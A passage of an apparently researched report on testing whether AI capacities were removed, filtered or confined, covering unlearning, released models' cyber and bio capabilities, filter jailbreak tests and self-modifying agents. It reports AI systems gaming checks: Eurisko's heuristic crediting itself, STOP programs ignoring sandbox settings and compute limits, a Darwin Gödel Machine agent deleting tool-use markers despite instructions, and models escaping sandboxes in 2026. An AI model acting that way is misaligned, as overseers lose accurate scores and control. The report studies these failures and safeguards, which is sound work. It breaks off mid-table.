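Stitching restored almost all the lost accuracy, even though some of the layers that unlearning had changed were still in use. In the control, the stitched models mostly chose the letter that was correct for the donor's version of the question. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the answer came from the donor's signals, and they warn that the restored accuracy does not by itself show that the receiver had kept the knowledge.

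That control does not rule out that the receiver's later layers computed the answer to the donor's question, because stitching also replaces the receiver's own processing of the options. This is plausible for RMU, which changed only three of the original model's layers.

A second experiment avoids the problem by making one fixed change to the unlearned model's internal signals, the same for every question and calculated without using the original model. This change raised the RMU model's accuracy on 891 separate questions from 31.0% to 48.9%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. A single fixed change cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge still in the model. The method recovered roughly 53% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 37% for ELM. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, did not decline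 in either model.

### Where internal and behavioural tests disagree

Applying a fixed change to a model's internal signals can show that a capacity was suppressed. This test doesn't need the comparison model or separated facts that a relearning test requires. Internal tests can also explain why a model fails. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. This fits the earlier finding by Łucki and colleagues that hazardous keywords activate RMU almost like a switch.

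But an internal test can miss knowledge that a behavioural test would find, because a failed probe rules out only the form of knowledge it was built to read. Sharma and Trivedi trained a linear probe on the RMU model to identify the letter of the correct answer, and it was right 33% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A probe that classified each option separately as correct or incorrect reached 48%. Li and colleagues' probes also missed knowledge that retraining later restored.

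Stitching can also overstate how much knowledge remains. Taken at face value, the stitched RMU model's 63.2% accuracy suggests that nearly all the knowledge was still there, but the fixed change, which had no help from the original model, recovered only about half of what was lost. The other half may be gone, or recovering it may take a different change or some retraining.

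## Released models whose makers reduced a dangerous capacity

The experiments on unlearning and filtering used models that researchers trained or altered for study. Some developers have also tried to reduce a dangerous capacity in models they then released to real users. But developers rarely release a matched model without the change, so outsiders can observe what the released model does but have to infer how much the change contributed.

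### People missing from Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model that draws pictures from text descriptions. The company had filtered adult images out of the training data. According to Fortune (2022), its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model able to draw both children and pornography was too dangerous, so the company had to remove one of the two abilities.

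The filter used a classifier that scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. According to the public model cards, version 2.0 was trained only on images that scored below 0.1. The filter would have removed a beach photograph that scored 0.3, even though the classifier rated it as probably harmless.

Stability AI confirmed in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had dramatically cut the number of people in the data. Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had greatly improved.

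Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks. It had trained version 2.0 further, first with the strict filter and then for 155,000 steps with the threshold raised to 0.98. The company reported better anatomy and hands, and said that the looser filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. A threshold of 0.98 excludes only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe, so the looser filter probably also let in some adult images that the strict one had caught.

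The improvement suggests that much of the lost performance came from the filter discarding harmless pictures. A more accurate filter could solve that problem, which is different from functional entanglement. But Stability AI also lists more data and more training among the differences between the two versions, so the looser filter may not explain all of the improvement.

Stability AI did not present the filter as permanent. The Decoder reported that when users protested, Mostaque told them they could fine-tune the model on the missing material.

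### What users inferred about the filters

Users also noticed that version 2.0 no longer imitated particular living artists well. Many concluded that the company had removed those artists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* stated that the company had deleted famous modern artists' names from the image labels but kept their work. Fortune reported that Mostaque denied filtering out artists and attributed the change to how the model encodes and receives data.

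His explanation is plausible, because version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the component that turns a written request into numbers for the image generator. If an artist's name appeared less often in the new encoder's training data, the encoder would guide the generator less well, even if the generator's training data still included all the artist's pictures. A capacity can disappear from a release as a side effect of an unrelated change, and users may mistake this for deliberate removal.

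A similar argument followed the release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. The model often drew badly distorted bodies, especially of people lying down, and many users blamed the removal of nude images. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), a Stability AI paper, confirms that the company filtered explicit images from the training data for this family of models. When Stability AI announced version 3.5 that October, it admitted that Medium had not fully met its standards or users' expectations, but did not attribute the problem to filtering.

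The training images were filtered and the model did produce distorted bodies, but the claim that the filtering caused the distortions is the users' inference. The experience with version 2.0 makes it credible. However, training choices unrelated to safety could also have produced the distortions, and only a second model trained on unfiltered images would settle the question.

### Viruses left out of Evo 2 and ESM3-open

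According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, and ESM3-open, which models proteins, left some viral data out of training. Evo 2's makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals, including humans, and plants), but not those of viruses that infect only bacteria. ESM3-open's makers excluded a large set of viral proteins.

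ESM3-open's makers published evidence that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and did little harm to its predictions for other proteins. This supports a claim of selective prevention in the model as released. It does not show how the model would respond to further training on viruses, which matters because both models are open-weight.

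In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of human-infecting viruses and measured how well it predicted viral sequences it had not seen. The fine-tuned model did better than both the original Evo 2 and a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the gain depended on the kind of virus in the data, not just on extra training.

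The fine-tuned model also had some success recognising coronavirus variants that evade immunity, although its fine-tuning data included no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. This weak result is far from a practical ability to design anything.

These results show that further training can improve a capacity the filter was meant to limit, but not how much of the filter's effect the training reversed, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. For example, a filtered model might score 20 on a test and 35 after fine-tuning. If an unfiltered twin would have scored 36, the recovery fraction is 15/16, or 94%, which would be strong evidence against the filter. If the twin would have scored 80, the fraction is 15/60, or 25%, which would be moderately good news for the filter.

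Some of the gain may be new ability rather than recovered ability. Even the unfiltered models in the controlled protein-model study predicted some viruses poorly, and an unfiltered Evo 2 might have done so too.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had filtered some harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pre-training data and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI expected that people with the weights could train the refusals away, so testing the models as released would not have been enough. Before the release, it therefore also trained its own model as an attacker might and tested the result.

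In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. They then compared the resulting models with OpenAI's own closed models and other developers' open-weight models.

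After this training, gpt-oss still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time. In both areas, OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these findings in its case for release.

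The claim is unusually complete because it specifies the capacities, the pressure, and a level of ability that the model has to stay below. However, that level is absolute, and the experiment was not designed to measure what the data filter contributed. A weak enough model could pass without any filter, and a model trained with an excellent filter could still fail because it might learn the dangerous subject efficiently from the new training.

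The absolute level is more useful for a release decision. The test's main weakness is that it covers only one team's effort in 2025. OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most people who would try to misuse the model, but others can combine the published weights with later training methods, better data and more capable tools. A comparison with o3 also becomes less reassuring if models at that level turn out to be more capable than evaluators realised.

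### A reduction during the training of Claude Opus 4.7

The models discussed so far are open-weight. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so its customers cannot run a relearning test, but they also cannot restore a capacity through further training.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The company planned to test new safeguards on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first of these. When it announced Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them relative to its other capabilities.

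Whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7's cyber skills did not prevent large gains in other areas. The Decoder reported that the model's accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose to 80.6% from 57.1% for Opus 4.6, and that it also improved significantly in biomolecular reasoning.

Anthropic said that it experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that the reduction worked. The company also said that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, both in cybersecurity and more broadly. A generally weaker model would probably be worse at cyberattacks even if no one had tried to reduce that ability. Measuring the reduction would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without that effort.

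### Opus 5 and the difference between finding and exploiting flaws

By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvements. Anthropic had also attributed the cyber skills of the smaller Sonnet 5 to general capabilities, not targeted training.

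Leaving cyber tasks out of training is a mild form of prevention. A model can still learn about security from ordinary text and from programming, since many programming skills also help in finding bugs. The natural comparisons are Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept from general release, and Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model.

The tests distinguish between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to take control or steal data. In OSS-Fuzz, a test that Anthropic built from 228 open-source projects, a model has to find a flaw without being told where to look. It earns 0.2 points for crashing the program through a memory error and up to 1 point for taking control of what the program does next. ExploitBench and the Firefox test start from known flaws and mainly test whether the model can exploit them. CyScenarioBench, from the company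 Irregular, requires the model to carry out a sequence of steps in a simulated network.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, share of challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

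On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but completed 4 exploits to Mythos 5's 13, from about 830 targets. Opus 5 also produced fewer exploits in the other tests, but the gap was smaller, with 59% as many as Mythos 5 in the Firefox test and 75% as many on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz figures alone would therefore overstate how far behind Opus 5 was. The Firefox result is also much firmer than the OSS-Fuzz one because it comes from more successes.

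Opus 5 was not deliberately trained on cyber tasks, yet it completed far more exploits than Opus 4.8. The number rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and increased sixfold in the Firefox test. Omitting this training may have slowed the growth of the capacity that Anthropic was most worried about, but did not stop it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an even smaller gap when it had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks, according to Anthropic's system card. Opus 5 completed an attack on the first network in 8 of 10 attempts, which was comparable to Mythos 5. On the second, which had some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It did not complete the attack on the third, an industrial control system, but got further on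 average than Mythos 5.

The Institute concluded that the two models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they had access. Its simulations included outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can make considerable progress using such weaknesses without writing a difficult new exploit, which may be why Opus 5's shortfall in that skill mattered so little. The simulations had no human defenders, so they do not show how either model would perform against a well-run company.

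### Other explanations for the gap with Mythos 5

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that Anthropic describes the gap in exploits as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive cyber training. The system card attributes Opus 5's cyber skills to general improvement, but it does not attribute the gap to the absence of that training.

Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ in more than cyber training. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic regarded as its most capable generally available model when it released Opus 5. Differences in size, data or total training could make Mythos 5 better at exploits. The missing cyber tasks can explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had useful cyber training that Opus 5 did not get.

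In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 completed 221 exploits and Opus 5 completed 131. The published results don't show how much of this gap of 90 came from leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. If an otherwise identical Opus 5 trained with those tasks had completed 140 exploits, the omission would account for 9 of the 90. If it had completed 221, the omission would account for the whole gap.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is specific to exploits. Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, whereas a model that was simply weaker should have fallen behind more evenly. However, developing an exploit takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin many correct ones. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time completes the task 67% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes the task only 36% of the time. A small difference in general ability can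 therefore look like a large difference in exploit development alone.

Other developers' models also give reason to doubt that leaving cyber tasks out of training is enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The Decoder reported that the Institute sees such results as part of a trend in which skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges from general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, the capacity is at least partly tied to the skills customers want these models to have, and leaving out explicit training in cyberattacks will become less and less effective.

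### Later Opus models

The gap between Opus 5 and the best Mythos model grew at first. On September 1, Anthropic reported that the new Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz, ExploitBench and the Firefox test.

Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). In 60 days, the Opus line had gone from well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits to at least level with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

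Opus 5's lower cyber capacity did not predict Opus 5.5's, but this does not show whether leaving cyber tasks out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, would have kept working. If Anthropic also left them out of Opus 5.5's training, general progress outweighed whatever protection the omission had given. If it included them, the reversal is unsurprising, because the restriction had been dropped.

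The later figures also show how much a score depends on the version of the test. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*, gives CyScenarioBench results of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. The July system card gave Opus 5 only 33.7% on a test of the same name, presumably because the challenges or settings were different. That 19-point difference is larger than the 13 points that separated Opus 5 from Mythos 5 in July. Combining scores from different system cards is therefore not a reliable way to measure how much a capacity has grown or shrunk.

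### Filters around a capable model

Anthropic relies on confinement to control what most customers can do with these models. In Opus 5, a small detector monitors the model's internal signals in every conversation. If it flags something, a separate language model helps determine whether to block the exchange. The filters let anyone search source code for flaws, which mainly helps people fix their own programs. They block penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers need more often.

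Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek. Opus 4.8 completed 22 Firefox exploits, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Many sensitive cyber requests to Opus 5.5 also go to Opus 4.8, 三村 reports. A customer may therefore see modest cyber skills even though the product's main model has very strong ones.

The model still has the capacity, but safeguards block it. Security professionals can apply to have some of the filters lifted, and Anthropic turned the safeguards off to get the scores in the table. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this is normal for such tests, including those in which Claude models broke into real systems.

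Outside testers tried to bypass Opus 5's filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to transfer easily to other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task without success. Anthropic concluded that it had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but acknowledged that the filters are not perfect.

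These are good results against limited effort. Criminals or governments could spend far more than 100 hours, although Anthropic can watch for their attempts and update the filters, which the maker of an open-weight model cannot do. Anthropic also found through use that the filters blocked legitimate security work. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions with Opus 5 than with Fable 5, whose stricter filters had blocked more of this work.

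### What outsiders can learn from a release

If a developer says that a released model cannot do something, users can quickly refute the claim with one reliable demonstration, without a matched model for comparison. Users may also find losses in performance that the developer's tests missed, because they try far more things than any retain domain covers. Stability AI's users discovered within days that its model had trouble generating people.

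The absence of reports that anyone has restored the capacity after a release is much weaker evidence. Suppose 20 groups restore a capacity in an open-weight model, and each has a 10% chance of publishing the result. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Groups with harmful plans are especially unlikely to publish. For a closed model, outsiders cannot attempt the most informative test.

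Developers could supply the missing comparison without training a whole second model. They often save copies of a model during training, and a company could continue training from one of these copies along two branches, one with the measure meant to reduce the dangerous capacity and one without it. It could then publish both branches' scores on dangerous and ordinary tasks, and give both the same adverse training, of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss. For a measure like the one in Opus 4.7, this would provide an estimate of the measure's effect rather than only a remark about an experiment.

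## Self-modifying programs with parts they may not change

Opus 5 changes only when Anthropic retrains it, so the company can test each version before release. A self-modifying program edits its own code as it runs, and may produce dozens of versions before anyone looks at them. Its designers can write-protect the parts they want to keep unchanged. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University resorted to write protection more than 40 years ago in Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next).

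### Eurisko and the heuristic that credited itself

Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could change another or create a new one. Each heuristic had a score of up to 1,000, called its Worth, for how useful it had been. Eurisko designed fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, with regular help from Lenat, who deleted heuristics he thought were bad.

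Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program created. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, which puzzled Lenat until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard he added. His solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He does not list what it contained, but it was meant to stop heuristics from manipulating their own evaluation. He also does not report whether it reduced Eurisko's performance or whether any heuristic later got around it. Outsiders could not check because the code did not become public until Lenat's death in 2023, according to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko.

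Eurisko probably lost little performance if the protection covered only evaluation and control. Lenat had made the control code editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt led to bugs. Eurisko would have lost more if the protection had covered all of its code. It learned that it could sometimes replace a slow equality test with a faster one, and a few of the resulting changes to its own code were real improvements, though most were useless or harmful.

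Another heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Designers can prevent the kind of score corruption H59 caused by protecting the scoring code, but this second heuristic could have destroyed Eurisko's ability to improve even if every score had been accurate. Designers can protect that ability too, by forbidding the program to change the procedure that produces its new versions, but this also prevents the program from improving the procedure.

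### An improver that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a program called an improver, which asks a language model for several new versions of some other program, scores them and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. The function û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks.

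With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better on average over successive rounds. One version that had evolved on a single puzzle was tested on five new tasks and beat the original improver on all of them, scoring 75.1% to the original's 21.2% on one. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell. Freezing the original improver would therefore have prevented both the gains with GPT-4 and the decline with GPT-3.5.

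The researchers first wrote limits on computation into the improver itself. Later versions often left them out, supposedly to simplify the code. When nothing enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those programs. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function and the connection to the language model. At least one generated program still tried to open a new connection with higher limits.

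Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often each model removed a safeguard it could edit. The original improver contained a setting that made it run new code in a sandbox. They generated 10,000 modified improvers with each model, then repeated the test with a warning not to change the setting.

| Model | Sandbox ignored, no warning | Sandbox ignored, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
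| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

Neither increase was statistically significant, so the warning had no detectable effect. The researchers found nothing openly malicious in the models' stated plans. The usual reason for dropping the sandbox was efficiency.

These rates are low, but a self-improving program makes many modifications. If each modification has an independent 0.42% chance of ignoring the sandbox, the chance that at least one of 1,000 modifications ignores it is 1 − 0.9958¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If ignoring the sandbox also raises the score, selection will tend to keep that version.

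In another case, STOP produced an "accuracy" of more than 1,000% because the generated code returned its predictions in an arrangement that the scoring function handled wrongly. Write protection could not have prevented this, because the program exploited a fault in the scoring code without changing it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-modification to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of agents instead of only the latest one:

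1. The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have few working descendants.
3. A fixed procedure analyses the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
4. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
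6. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agents could rewrite their own tools and ways of working, but not the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full set of Polyglot tasks, it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%, which suggests the improvement on the 50 tasks was inflated.

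### A perfect score from missing markers

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to tackle false reports of tool use. The language model sometimes wrote what looked like the results of software tests without running any. To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code add markers to its records of real tool use. If the markers appeared in text written by the model, the model had imitated a record. An agent could score up to 2 points, and could earn the second only if its logs contained no false reports.

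One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another got the full 2 points after only two modifications in its line of descent, without solving the underlying problem. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing.

The scoring code was intact, and the agent could not read it because the researchers had hidden it after finding that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the score depended on markers produced by code the agent could edit. To prevent this, designers would also have to protect the code that records tool use, or record tool use from outside the agent. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

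### What it cost to freeze the modifying agent

The DGM experiments also measured how much performance the system loses when it can't change the procedure that produces new versions. In one comparison, the original agent made every modification, so new agents could still have better tools for programming tasks but never used them to modify other agents. Two more comparisons changed how the system chose parents. The last column shows how much of the full system's gain each version achieved.

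| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| Modifying agent frozen | 39.0% | 28.0% | 63% and 58% |
| Parent is always the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | 66% and 67% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 10% and 0% |

Freezing the modifying agent lowered scores by 11 percentage points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, or roughly 40% of the improvement. This was partly because the frozen agent broke more of the agents it modified. In the SWE-bench experiment, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

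The exact performance loss is uncertain. On the small Polyglot set, 10 points is a difference of five tasks. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance variation between its runs is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The published results include no such figure for the frozen version. The loss also depends on when the designers freeze the agent and how long they run the system. This experiment froze the weakest version, and a later one might have done better. But the frozen system's progress slowed early, so the gap would probably have grown in a longer run.

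The last row of the table shows that freedom to self-modify can help little by itself. Those agents could improve how they made modifications, but they had no archive to return to, so one bad change made later progress harder. The system with a frozen modifying agent and an archive did much better.

The DGM's scoring code was off limits in every version, so none of these differences measures the cost of protecting it.

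### Mutation rates that evolved too low

In one digital evolution experiment, protecting the ability to improve would have raised performance. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues let Avida's digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates. Each offspring had a 50% chance of getting a rate slightly different from its parent's, and selection determined which rates spread.

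The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, running 50 populations at each rate for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per offspring. They then let the rate evolve from two starting points, one above this value and one far below it.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value | 14.45 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 per offspring | 4.61 |
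| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 per offspring | 1.23 |

The first two rows differ by 9.84 on a logarithmic scale, so typical fitness was about 7 billion times higher at the fixed rate. The ratio is so large partly because every rewarded logic function doubles an Avida organism's speed, and 7 billion is about 33 doublings. In populations that started with too high a rate, the rate fell past the best value and kept falling.

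Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, and at the best fixed mutation rate only about 1% of offspring had no mutations. A lineage that mutates less therefore has an immediate advantage, although it will find fewer improvements later. When Clune and colleagues had organisms with this rate compete against otherwise identical ones that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms took over in all 50 trials, in fewer than 40 generations. Selection depends only on immediate advantage, whereas the agents in the theorems on self-modification consider later effects.

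The result depended on how hard it was to reach the next improvement. In simplified environments where organisms could improve through small, beneficial steps, the rate evolved close to the best value, and these populations did slightly better than those with a fixed rate. When improvement first required several harmful changes, the rate evolved to be far too low. A lower rate also meant a longer wait for the next improvement, which gave even lower rates more time to spread.

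*Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* draws a parallel with Earl and Deem's simulation of evolving proteins and suggests, based on both studies, that the best mutation rate can depend on the circumstances. In the protein simulation, selection favoured larger genetic changes when the environment changed faster or more drastically, so selection does not always reduce variation. But Clune and colleagues also tested changing environments in Avida, and the mutation rates that evolved were still too low.

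Self-improving agents can run into the same problem if their designers keep only the versions that score best now. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants. An archive like the DGM's helps because it preserves agents whose advantages appear only later. Fixing the mutation rate solved the problem in Avida, but the researchers had to test many values to find a good one. A badly chosen fixed rate could have been worse than letting the rate evolve.

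### Agents from 2026 with fixed evaluators

Recent systems let agents change more of the improvement procedure, but not the evaluator. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the DGM so that agents could also rewrite the procedure that decides what to modify. Evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the original DGM, so the DGM's fixed modifying procedure had apparently done little to limit its progress in programming. In other areas, such as reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, the new system did significantly better than the DGM. Versions without self-improvement made little or no progress. How much freezing the modifying procedure limits performance therefore seems to depend on how well the designers' first version suits the task, since a procedure written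 for programming may work poorly in other areas.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) also lets the improvement procedure change itself, but the procedure cannot read, train on or modify the independent evaluator. The block on reading matters because an agent that had seen the evaluator's questions could prepare for them without getting better at the task.

*Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, puts its grading code and spending limits in a protected core. It scores solutions in a separate sandbox and never relies on an agent's own account of what it ran. If a modification produces a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review. The developers saw no tampering, but they did not search the records systematically, so they don't treat this as a measured rate. They found that agents could have exploited two of the checking programs the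 human operator had written, which stayed in use for a full round before anyone fixed them.

A protected evaluator can also be incomplete. In *SEIS* (2026), agents rewrite inference engines, the software that runs a language model. One early engine matched the original model's probabilities on every multiple-choice question but did worse at writing out answers to mathematics problems. Later, some engines saved work by calculating only part of the model's vocabulary. The researchers discovered this by reading the code. All of these engines had passed every test in use at the time.

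The people running the SEIS experiments revised the evaluation themselves. When write protection stops agents from editing the evaluator, someone else has to find and repair its faults, and scores do not reflect that extra work. Better tests could also help the agents. After the researchers added a check that exposed a hidden fault, one agent ran into the fault and fixed it.

SEIS suggests letting agents revise the evaluation in future, but *L3M* (2026) warns that an agent that has to prove its software correct could make the proof easier by weakening the statement or adding an assumption. L3M therefore requires someone other than the agent doing the optimising to hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

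Protecting the evaluator leaves other safeguards open to change. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading code and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, which it says reliably blocks direct tampering. But it reports that a few corrupted training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turn off security checks in later, harmless tasks. If those checks are outside the protected part and the evaluator doesn't test for them, the agent can turn them off without lowering its score.

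### The measured price of protecting the evaluation

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, found that locking the scoring code added about 2% to running time when an agent changed nothing, and 25–31% when agents were editing. These agents worked on single tasks and did not improve themselves over many rounds. The DGM needed two weeks for its SWE-bench run, and a 25–31% increase would add about four days.

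That adds time, whereas freezing the DGM's modifying agent made the final result worse. There is little reason to expect the same loss from locking the scoring code, because an agent can get better at programming without changing its own test. It may lose points it would have gained by cheating, but those points would not have reflected its programming ability.

Checking every modification before accepting it can make a system much slower. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) tests proposed changes against protected cases that the agent must still handle correctly. With this oversight, the system used 1.25 times as much context (the text the model has to process) and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long as without it.

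The checks detected 211 conflicts with protected cases, so unrestricted self-modification would have caused losses. They probably missed others, because the system reran at most two protected cases per round. The agents in the experiments were not trying to get around the checks. The protected cases measured reliability on tasks, so a change that made an agent less safe but no less reliable could still pass.

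## Incident reports from sandboxed systems

Developers who put a system in a sandbox claim only that its dangerous capacity cannot affect anything important. A relearning test would not check this claim, because nobody disputes that the capacity is there. Developers have to test whether the boundary holds when the system's task creates an incentive to cross it. The system must also be unable to change the boundary, unlike in the Self-Taught Optimizer, whose programs could edit the sandbox setting.

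### Tierra's virtual machine

Confinement seems to have worked in Tierra, the digital world in which Thomas Ray's parasites evolved. Ray worried that self-copying programs evolving on a real computer might become viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate, so in his 1991 paper he argued for running them only on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Tierra's programs consisted of instructions that only the simulated processor could carry out. On any other computer they would be plain data, which Ray considered no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

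Ray did not have to anticipate every way a program might copy itself, because a program that evolved a new way could still copy itself only into simulated memory. In the 1990s he built a network version of Tierra, in which programs could read information about other computers and move to them over a real network. The programs could still run only inside Tierra's virtual machine, on computers that had the Tierra software.

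The argument assumes that the simulator has no fault through which a program could affect the real computer. Tierra did little to test that assumption, because its programs spread by copying themselves inside the simulated world. The argument also doesn't apply to AI agents based on language models, because they write code for real computers, so whatever gets out of their sandboxes can run elsewhere.

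### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported several incidents in which their models reached external systems during tests or training, either because there was no boundary or because a model got past one. Many of the tasks also gave the models a reason to look outside, which is a separate fault because it makes them more likely to try to get past any boundary.

| Setting | State of the boundary | Reason to look outside |
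|---|---|---|
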